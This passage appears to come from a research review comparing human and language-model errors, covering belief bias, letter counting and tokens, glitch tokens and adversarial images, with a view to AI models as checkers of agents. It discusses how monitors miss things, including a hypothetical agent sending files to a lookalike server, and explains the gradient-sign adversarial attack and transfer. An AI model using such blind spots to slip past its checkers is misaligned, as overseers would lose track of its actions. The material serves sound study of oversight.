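Lampinen and colleagues found a less human pattern on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct cards to turn over are D and 7, since only these could break the rule, but people often pick D and 3, the two cards named in it. Realistic rules, such as one that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, can make the puzzle easier for people, and they helped the models too. However, the larger models generally did better than people, and models more often made the mistake of picking an irrelevant card like F. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers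 scored the models, because in some cases a different scoring method gave more human-like errors.

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used syllogisms about unrelated categories, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, to remove the influence of belief. They compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with data from 139 people. On syllogisms with a valid conclusion, the best models chose a correct one about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The syllogisms that were hard for the models were a subset of those that were hard for people.

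People also make some of the remaining errors. Given that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% correctly conclude that some chemists are not artists. The models were prone to the same confident mistakes, the larger ones slightly more so. The models also almost never answered that no conclusion follows, which is correct for 37 of the 64 possible pairs of premises. People had a much milder form of this weakness.

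### Smaller gaps in newer models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They started with 40 and made three more versions of each by reordering the premises, replacing the categories with nonsense words such as "blargs", or doing both. Their measure of belief bias is a model's accuracy on congruent syllogisms, where logic and belief agree, minus its accuracy on incongruent ones, where they conflict. Six of the 14 models show the range:

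| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

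The largest gaps probably exaggerate the bias. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so only 38 of the 160 conclusions were believable. A model that rejected every argument would be right on 78% of congruent syllogisms and 26% of incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so much of its gap could come from a general tendency to reject arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many, which could explain its negative gap.

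The small gaps are more trustworthy, because a model that gets more than 99% of syllogisms right makes too few errors for belief bias to produce a large gap. Model size alone doesn't explain the small gaps, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) also supports the decline in belief bias among the strongest models. It repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models and no longer found the biased errors that earlier studies had reported. Models may do well on classic tests partly because they saw them in training, but the best models in Poddar and colleagues' study did equally well on the versions with nonsense words.

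The bias has lasted longer in small models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest on syllogisms whose conclusions agreed or conflicted with common knowledge. When Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, judged each argument directly, it was 84% accurate and its content effect was 14.7 points. The team then used the model only to translate each sentence into formal logic, and a theorem-proving program decided whether the conclusion followed. Accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3 points. When the model judged the translated formulas itself, it did worse than with the original text, and its content effect was 20.2 points. The formulas still contained recognisable words, so translation alone did not hide the subject matter.

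Kartáč and colleagues also warn against reading much into small effects. They calculated that an unbiased model with 98% accuracy would be expected to show a content effect of about 2.3 points on the contest's test set by chance. Only four entries had an effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

A related bias remains common when models have to revise a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models did this properly when new evidence conflicted with the conclusion, and found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, though extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

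How long models will share people's belief bias therefore depends on the model and on how it answers. The best models of 2025 already showed almost no belief bias on short, explicit arguments. An AI checker built on such a model would be a useful second reader for a person who tends to accept believable conclusions. A small model that screens thousands of records with quick verdicts could still make the same mistake as the person. There is less evidence about long records of an agent's work, where the premises may be many pages apart and some may be unstated.

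### "Valid" and "true" inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the bias inside ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms built from categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Their measure of the content effect compares accuracy on believable and unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averages the two differences:

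CE = ½ × [(A<sub>VB</sub> − A<sub>VU</sub>) + (A<sub>IU</sub> − A<sub>IB</sub>)]

A is accuracy, V and I stand for valid and invalid, and B and U stand for believable and unbelievable. A model that rejected everything would score 0 on this measure, so it avoids the problem with Poddar and colleagues' gap. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without written reasoning, its accuracies were 100% and 60.9% on valid arguments, and 98.0% and 67.5% on invalid ones. Its content effect was ½ × (0.391 + 0.305), or 0.348. By the same formula, the students in Evans and colleagues' three experiments had effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.65, though on different material.

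Belief affected people's judgements more on invalid arguments, where a plausible conclusion led them to accept bad reasoning. It affected Qwen2.5-32B's judgements slightly more on valid arguments, where an odd conclusion led the model to reject good reasoning. If the same pattern held when checking an AI agent, a person would be more likely to pass a faulty justification, and the model would be more likely to raise a false alarm.

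At each layer, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged this activity over cases where a model was about to answer "valid", then subtracted the average for cases where it was about to answer "invalid". The result is a direction in which the activity shifts as the model moves towards "valid". They found a second direction by asking the model whether single statements, such as "some dogs are cats", were true or false.

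The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This overlap could have arisen only because both tasks have two possible answers, so the researchers also found directions for two other such tasks, judging whether a request is harmful and which of two categories includes the other. Their cosine similarity to the "valid" direction was only −0.17 to 0.13.

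They then tested whether the overlap affects the models' answers by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity, or subtracting it, to push the model towards one answer or the other. In the later layers, steering with the "valid" direction reliably flipped judgements of validity, and steering with the "true" direction flipped judgements of truth. In some of those layers, each direction also flipped the other judgement, so pushing a model towards "true" could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models whose two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects.

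Steering could also reduce the bias. The researchers took a model's average activity while it judged validity and subtracted its average activity while it judged truth. Adding 1.5 times this difference to one layer of Qwen2.5-32B cut its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at about 82%.

Telling the models to reason step by step also reduced the effect, to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, but it did not make the two directions significantly less alike. The written reasoning seems to help a model reach the right answer even though its internal representations of "valid" and "true" still overlap. If that explanation is right, the bias could return whenever a model has to answer quickly. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activity only just before the final answer, so their experiments don't show how the reasoning helps.

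### Soup, stew and compass points

Most reasoning doesn't come as two premises and a conclusion. Studdiford and Lupyan used everyday scenes that mostly contain nothing unbelievable, but details that shouldn't matter still change people's answers. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly say that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% say so when the coffee is replaced with stew. Presumably most people associate stew with the stove, so they answer as if the stew were on it.

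The compass scenes follow the same pattern. A city or a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. It is still north of Ali, because turning around doesn't move anything. People were right 64% of the time about distant places such as Chicago and 58% of the time about nearby objects such as paintings. The model whose answers best matched people's, gemma-4-12b, leaned towards the wrong answer for both, and more strongly for nearby objects.

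People often fail to use knowledge they have. Most people who read that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder could work out that the soup was on the table. But they failed when they had to predict what would happen to soup on the table. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and, later in the same session, repeated the questions each person had missed. People often made the same mistake again, and some wrote explanations defending it, so they were not just guessing.

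The correlation of 0.89 between people's difficulties and gemma-4-12b's, reported in the first section, needs some care because it compares average scores for 22 combinations of topic and question format and comes from the model that best matched people. The match was weaker on individual questions, with a correlation of 0.40 in a further set of scenes that differed only in a detail such as coffee or stew. That is still evidence that people and the model make errors on the same items, but there are many questions that only one of them gets wrong.

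Studdiford and Lupyan use "neurons" to mean attention heads, components that carry information between the words of a prompt. To sort the heads, they ran a model on a scene, then replaced one head's activity with its activity from a slightly different scene. The second scene changed either a word that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "painting" to "mountain", or one that should, such as "north" to "south". They classed a head as sensitive to content if the first kind of swap changed the model's answer more, and as sensitive to abstract structure if the second kind did.

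Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The content-sensitive heads again mattered more in the combined results from 15 models.

### Fewer errors, but which ones remain?

Studdiford and Lupyan say that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 matched people's answers less well than some weaker models did because they avoided mistakes that people often made. The researchers could not examine the internal workings of the strongest models, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether these models use abstract rules or a better form of pattern matching.

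A model that is right 90% of the time makes few errors to compare with people's, which limits how well its scores can track theirs. A weaker match overall therefore doesn't mean that the remaining errors are unlike ours. DeepSeek-R1 still tracked human difficulty to some extent, writing longer reasoning on the questions that people more often got wrong.

Human and model errors overlap more clearly in abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation for something. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and reasoning models on 160 such problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, on those it got wrong. These figures imply that the model missed about 11% of the problems and that φ between the model and a typical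 participant was about 0.26. Some of the overlap could come from faulty answer keys, because a wrong key marks everyone who reasons well as wrong on the same problem. Kartáč and colleagues found that 10 of their system's 21 apparent errors on practice data were mistakes in the data.

Several other studies suggest that stronger models' errors become more human-like:

- In *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), researchers tested three generations of GPT on 61 problems, using a psychological theory to identify human-like fallacies. GPT-3 gave such answers 18% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4.
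- *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applied the same theory to newly generated problems. The models that users rated more highly had a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacies, though the correlation was modest, at 0.36.
- *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used puzzles about finding a hidden rule and compared only the 56 on which people and every model made errors. A classifier could tell weaker models' errors from people's more easily than stronger models' errors.

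*CogGym* (2026), which draws on experiments from 100 psychology papers, found no sign that more capable models are less human-like. But only 11 of its 258 experiments reported accuracy, and many of the topics, such as moral judgement, have no agreed right answers. On those topics, a model can't become less human-like by avoiding people's mistakes.

These results are compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's, because a model can make far fewer errors overall while a larger share of its remaining errors are ones people also make. Suppose a person misses 30 of 100 faulty arguments. A weak model misses 40, including 20 that the person also misses, so φ is 0.36. A stronger model misses only 5, but the person also misses 4 of them, so φ is 0.25. The correlation is lower, and the pair lets through 4 faulty arguments instead of 20. But the person would catch half of the weak model's misses and only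 one in five of the stronger model's. For a checker, the share of the model's misses they would catch matters most, and measuring it requires comparing the same people and models on the same items.

### Copying people or learning from the same world

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why models and people share content effects. Models could copy the bad reasoning in text that people wrote, or both could learn to rely on plausibility because most of what they encounter is believable, so doing so usually works. Bertolazzi and colleagues add a version of the second explanation. Most valid arguments in print also have true premises, so a model may see too few valid arguments with false conclusions to learn the difference between "valid" and "true".

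The two explanations predict different results from changing the training text. If models copy people's mistakes, removing faulty arguments from the text should reduce the bias. If they learn the bias because the world described in the text is mostly believable, it should survive that change but shrink when the text includes many valid arguments with absurd conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, in which researchers would change the training data and then test for the bias.

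The best evidence about what causes belief bias in people still comes from the students who thought aloud. It is indirect, because Evans and colleagues concluded that some of the explanations rationalised answers the students had reached in other ways. A model's written reasoning could mislead in the same way, but researchers can at least compare it with the model's internal activity.

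## Counting letters: errors that come from tokens

Unlike anchoring and belief bias, miscounting the letters in a word is an error that people rarely make if they have time to look. It is the best-known error of this kind in language models. In 2024, leading models often answered that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. This is correct but incomplete, because models can learn which letters each token contains, and they also miscount things that aren't letters.

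### How text becomes tokens

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to cut text into tokens. Developers take a large collection of text, treat every character as a separate unit, and count which two units most often appear side by side. They join that pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, then count again. After many thousands of rounds, common words have become single units, while rarer words remain in several pieces. The resulting list of units is the model's vocabulary, which for GPT-4o contains about 200,000 tokens.

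Tokens save computation because a model makes a separate prediction for each unit it writes. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the answer "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which GPT-4o writes in six predictions. It would need 25 if it wrote one letter at a time.

GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of values for each number. These values start out random, so any information they hold about spelling has to be learned in training. The pieces also change with a leading space, a bracket or a capital letter. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" that use 22 different tokens between them. A model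 has to learn separately that all of these spell the same word.

### Adding up the letters

The letters are hidden from the model, but the number of r's is still recoverable. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, sets out the argument. If joining the tokens z₁ to zₙ gives back the original text, every r in the text lies inside exactly one token, so:

r's in the text = r's in z₁ + r's in z₂ + … + r's in zₙ

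Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store how many times each letter appears in each token and add up the right entries. For the letter "r" in "strawberry", this gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. For GPT-4o, a table of 200,000 tokens and 26 letters would have 5.2 million entries, which is small for a model with billions of parameters. This shows that exact counting is possible, but not that any trained model does it this way, and Boman reports no experiments.

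Models do learn a lot about spelling from ordinary text. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a token-based model with 7.5 billion parameters spelled words correctly 91.5% of the time and spelled them backwards correctly 80.6% of the time. It was far worse at using that knowledge, and succeeded only 16.4% of the time when it had to delete a given letter from a word.

### Training on r's

Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many r's were in each of 7,790 English words, chosen at random with an even spread of lengths, and it got 1,188 wrong. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a separate set of words labeled with the correct number of r's and repeated the test. They did the same for "a" and "m". The table shows the percentage of words each version got wrong.

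| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Fine-tuning did not change the tokenizer, so tokens can't be a fixed barrier to counting. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That would not explain why training on r also removed most of the errors on m. Perhaps GPT-4o already had most of the information about m, and training on r taught it to use that information. It did not improve on "a", so it did not learn a general method of counting letters.

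### Repeated letters predict errors better than tokens do

Uzan and Pinter (2026) ran the largest test of how tokens affect models' answers to questions about letters, *CharBench*. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and asked four kinds of question about them: how often a letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a letter first and last occurs. They tested seven models from 2024 or earlier and told them to reply with only a number, so the models could not spell out the string first.

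Average accuracy across all four tasks was 50.3%. The easiest task was counting a letter, as in the "strawberry" question, which models got right 77.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 89.5% on it. When models had to find a letter's last position, they were right 32.4% of the time.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each property of a word was correlated with a correct answer. For counting a letter, the correlations were:

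| Property of the word | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Times the letter occurs | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | +0.01 |

A negative number means that models did worse as the property increased. The number of times the letter occurred was the best predictor, and the number of tokens hardly mattered. None of these correlations is strong, so most of the variation in errors has some other source.

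Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position than for counting letters. GPT-4o's accuracy on position questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, and this was the strongest correlation for that model. This makes sense, because the number of r's in "berry" is one fact about the token, while locating an r requires knowing the order of the token's letters and the lengths of the tokens before it.

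Uzan and Pinter also compared which questions the models got wrong. The models' errors barely overlapped when the task was to count a letter, so a second model would have caught most of the first one's mistakes. But most pairs of models shared many errors when the task was to find a letter's last position.

### The right count inside and the wrong answer outside

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of the errors inside small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

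The researchers next trained simple classifiers to read the correct number from the models' internal activity. In most layers, the classifiers succeeded more than 80% of the time on words they had not seen, including when the model's own answer was wrong. In the last layers, the probability of the correct answer fell and the probability of the model's habitual answer rose. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30%. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions behaved similarly.

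A classifier can extract information that a model never uses, so these results don't prove that the models counted the letters and then discarded the answer. Still, they fit Conde and colleagues' finding that modest training removes most errors. They may also explain why repeated letters are hard. Uzan and Pinter found that models usually counted too few, and a model that tends to give small counts will be right about words with one r but wrong about words with three.

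Models also miscount things other than letters. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced errors in counting repeated whole tokens to how models route information internally. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted the items in lists of random strings more accurately than in lists whose items had about a quarter as many tokens. In one test with 11 items, Qwen 32B answered "12" 85% of the time.

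### Showing models the letters

Models do better on some letter tasks when they read individual letters. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that read one byte at a time (one character in English) and compared them with token-based models of the same size. On a benchmark of spelling and letter editing, the byte models scored at least 99% at every size from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, while the token-based models scored 70% to 81%. The byte models also did more computation per word, which may account for some of the gap.

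Giving models information about letters did not always fix these errors. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, the byte-reading model spelled better than the token-based one but was slightly worse at inserting a letter, with 7.8% right compared with 9.6%. Rabe and colleagues kept the tokens and added information about each token's spelling to its values, but this raised the accuracy of a model with about 800 million parameters at counting a letter only from 12.6% to 27.4%.

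Larni, Nahed and colleagues (*SyntaxBench*, 2026) give tokens a larger role than Uzan and Pinter do. They tested eight open models on tasks that included counting all the letters in a word. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words that were a single token to 46.2% on words of six or more tokens. Longer words have more tokens, though, so some of this drop probably comes from length. Random strings break into more tokens than English words of the same length, yet where accuracy clearly differed between the two, it was nearly always higher on the random strings. Larni and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on how many letters each token contains, which averaged 3.2 in the English words and 1.9 in the random strings.

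The common explanation therefore needs correcting. Because of tokens, a model learns spelling indirectly and has trouble finding where a letter is in a word. But when it counts how often a letter occurs, the larger problem seems to be turning its knowledge of spelling into the right answer.

### The famous question and its variants

By late 2025, leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong. Adding an r and a distracting bracket was enough to make Gemini fail. These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models went wrong.

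Part of the improvement probably came from training on the question itself. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user had asked Gemini 2.0 models about a misspelling with four r's. Several answered three, and one used the normal spelling in its reply.

ChatGPT's official account announced on 28 April 2026 that it could count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three r's. One user was told it had one, and GPT-5.5 answered two, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026). In July, OpenAI's new voice model, GPT-Live-1, counted two e's in "seventeen", which has four (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*). Two months later, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled the word aloud letter by letter and still answered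 three. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running GPT-Live-1 and had not passed the question to a stronger model (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*).

The 2026 failures are mostly in quick answers, often from models that are not a company's strongest. Extended reasoning usually helps, but in Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes, words that read the same backwards, 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. When models had to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words, the best was right 6.75% of the time. A person would find that task tedious but could do it by counting.

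### Glitch tokens

Some tokens make a model fail at tasks as simple as repeating a word. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described these glitch tokens in early 2023. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space in front, originally a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute". The username was probably common in the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text it used to train the model, so the token's values barely changed from their random starting point.

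Researchers have since automated the search for glitch tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises three methods. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of tokens with similar values, GlitchProber uses the unusual internal activity that glitch tokens cause, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. Researchers were still working on repairs in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposed splitting the affected text into different tokens without changing the model. This can work because the smaller pieces may have appeared many times in the training data even if the whole hardly ever did.

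Glitch tokens cause a failure that is more clearly machine-only than miscounting letters. They are entries in a model's vocabulary that it rarely or never saw in training, and people have no equivalent. Someone who has never seen "SolidGoldMagikarp" can still read and copy it. AI checkers that share a tokenizer and much of their training text could fail on the same glitch token, while a person reading the same record would have no trouble.

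### The letters that readers miss

People are especially likely to overlook letters in very common short words, a result first reported by Corcoran. Psychologists call this the missing-letter effect. For example, "The roof of the farm was the gift of a friend of the family" contains eight f's, but a reader who counts them quickly may miss the three in "of". *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* describes the usual experiment, in which people read a text for its meaning while marking every word that contains a certain letter.

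In the influential Guidance-Organization model, part of the effect comes from readers recognising common words as wholes before they identify the letters, which sounds like tokenization. The effect also arises because words at the edge of vision are too blurred for readers to make out single letters, and because readers don't need to process words they can predict. Readers can miss whole words for a similar reason. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* cites experiments by Staub and colleagues in which people often failed to notice that a short word such as "of" was missing or repeated.

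People and language models both tend to find too few letters, but they miss them in different kinds of words. Readers miss letters in the most common words. Boman cites a study by Fu and colleagues (2024) in which word frequency had little effect on models' counting errors, while word length, the number of tokens and repeated letters mattered more.

People and models also miscount letters for different reasons. People miss letters in "of" because they are reading for meaning, and they will find those letters if they stop and look again. A model receives tokens instead of letters, so it can't check the same way. It can write the word out one letter at a time, which often helps, but it has to produce the spelling from what it learned in training. Experts can miss a letter too. Conde and colleagues' article gives the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", which would spell "strrawberry",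 with four r's. Anyone who checks the tokens against the word can see the mistake, so letter counting still fits the definition of a machine-only failure, which allows people enough time.

Suppose an agent sends files to a server whose address differs from the approved one by a single letter. An AI checker might miss the difference because it receives the address as tokens rather than individual letters. Human checkers are often short on time, and one skimming hundreds of lines might also miss it, but because they read the address they expected. An ordinary program that compares the two addresses character by character would catch it.

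## Images and text altered to cause mistakes

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately found or altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for people to notice, which make an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) confidently name the wrong object. People who have time to look still name the right object, but experiments since 2018 have shown that such changes also push people's choices slightly in the same direction, and that one kind of network can produce changes that alter what most people see. The failure may therefore not be limited to machines. Similarly, adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem can make a language model get it wrong.

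### Making an adversarial image

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. It calculates a score for every category and picks the category with the highest score. To train the classifier, a program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would raise or lower its error. The program then shifts those numbers in the direction that lowers the error.

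An attacker can use the same calculation in reverse. The network stays fixed, and the gradient shows how changing each number in the picture would affect the error. The attacker then moves every number a tiny step in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, y is the correct category and θ is the network's learned parameters. J is the error and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and ε sets its size. In one example, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. The network classified the altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although the picture looked the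 same to people.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results, answering "gibbon" if the total is positive and "panda" if it is negative. A colour picture 224 points wide and 224 high has 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.005, moving every number by 0.007 in whichever direction increases the total adds 0.007 × 0.005 × 150,528, or about 5.3. A picture that scored −3 would then score +2.3, and under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the classifier's confidence in "gibbon" would rise from 5% to 91%. In a picture with only 1,000 numbers, the same changes would add 0.035.

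Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total in this example by about 0.014. This is why a network can work despite visible random noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

Real networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they respond to small changes in an input in a similar way. On handwritten digits, one network misread 89.4% of the images altered with the formula, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were much larger than in the panda picture, though people could still read the digits. Adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training set, cut that error rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise hardly helped.

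### One image, many networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried, and published ordinary photographs that, once altered, the well-known network AlexNet classified as ostriches. A classifier of handwritten digits got every altered image wrong, but correctly identified 51% of digits covered in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them.

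Many images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different pictures. Researchers call this transfer. Images made to fool one simple digit classifier fooled a similar one 87.1% of the time, but images made to fool that second classifier fooled a network with more layers only 2% of the time. Transfer could make two AI checkers miss the same case.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation for why small changes fool a classifier and why the same changes often fool other classifiers. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps it choose the right category, whether or not people can see the pattern. Some of these patterns are real but so faint that a tiny change can reverse them.

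Their definitions are for a choice between two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any property of a picture that can be expressed as a number. It is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. For example, if two features both average 0.5 and an attacker can lower the first average by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, the first still averages 0.4, while the second falls to −0.3 and points to the wrong category. The second feature is useful but not robust, and training a network only for accuracy does not favor the first over it.

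Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a new network on pictures that would all look mislabelled to a person. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then tested the new network on normal pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
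| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking result, because the labels contradicted everything visible in those pictures. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned from the dogs' visible shape would call normal dogs cats. The network could only have scored 43.7% by learning from the faint patterns that the alterations introduced.

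This also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures will learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial images more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the mislabelled pictures.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there could be other causes, and cited Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial images that don't use such patterns and don't transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the faint patterns rest on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones, so they may be less alien than they look. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead propose superposition as the cause. In superposition, a network packs more features into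 its internal activity than it has room to keep separate, so a small change can disturb several at once. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this with the account by Ilyas and colleagues, and proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack together.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

If the faint patterns are real properties of pictures, people's vision might also respond to them a little. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered each picture to fool ten networks at once, because images that fool many networks are more likely to fool a new one. They also gave the networks a layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze.

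Participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of a random black-and-white pattern. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, which people could notice but which did not change what the picture showed. To check that the alterations did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also tested each alteration upside down on an upright picture. This disturbed the picture by the same amount but no longer affected networks.

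In another part of the experiment, neither answer on offer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked "dog" more often than chance in cases like this, and likewise for other categories the alteration favoured. When the right answer was available, 29 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on pictures with the upside-down alteration.

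*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants. Participants made errors on the altered pictures about 4 to 9 percentage points more often than on the upside-down controls. By comparison, the alterations in the 2018 study fooled networks that had not been used to make them between 57% and 89% of the time.

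The 2018 result depended on the brief display, since people with no time limit generally named the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations. The brain may use extra time to correct its first impression, through feedback connections that the tested networks lacked. Or people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different images.

### Guessing what the machine saw

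*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people can tell why a network went wrong. Participants saw images that had fooled networks and guessed which label the machine had chosen. Many of the images were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs. A network had confidently named these patterns as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one, and they agreed with the network 74% of the time.

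For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance, which was usually around 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this measure can mislead. When there were 48 possible labels, a participant could count as agreeing after matching the network on only two of 48 images. By this standard, 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network. They recalculated the results as average agreement:

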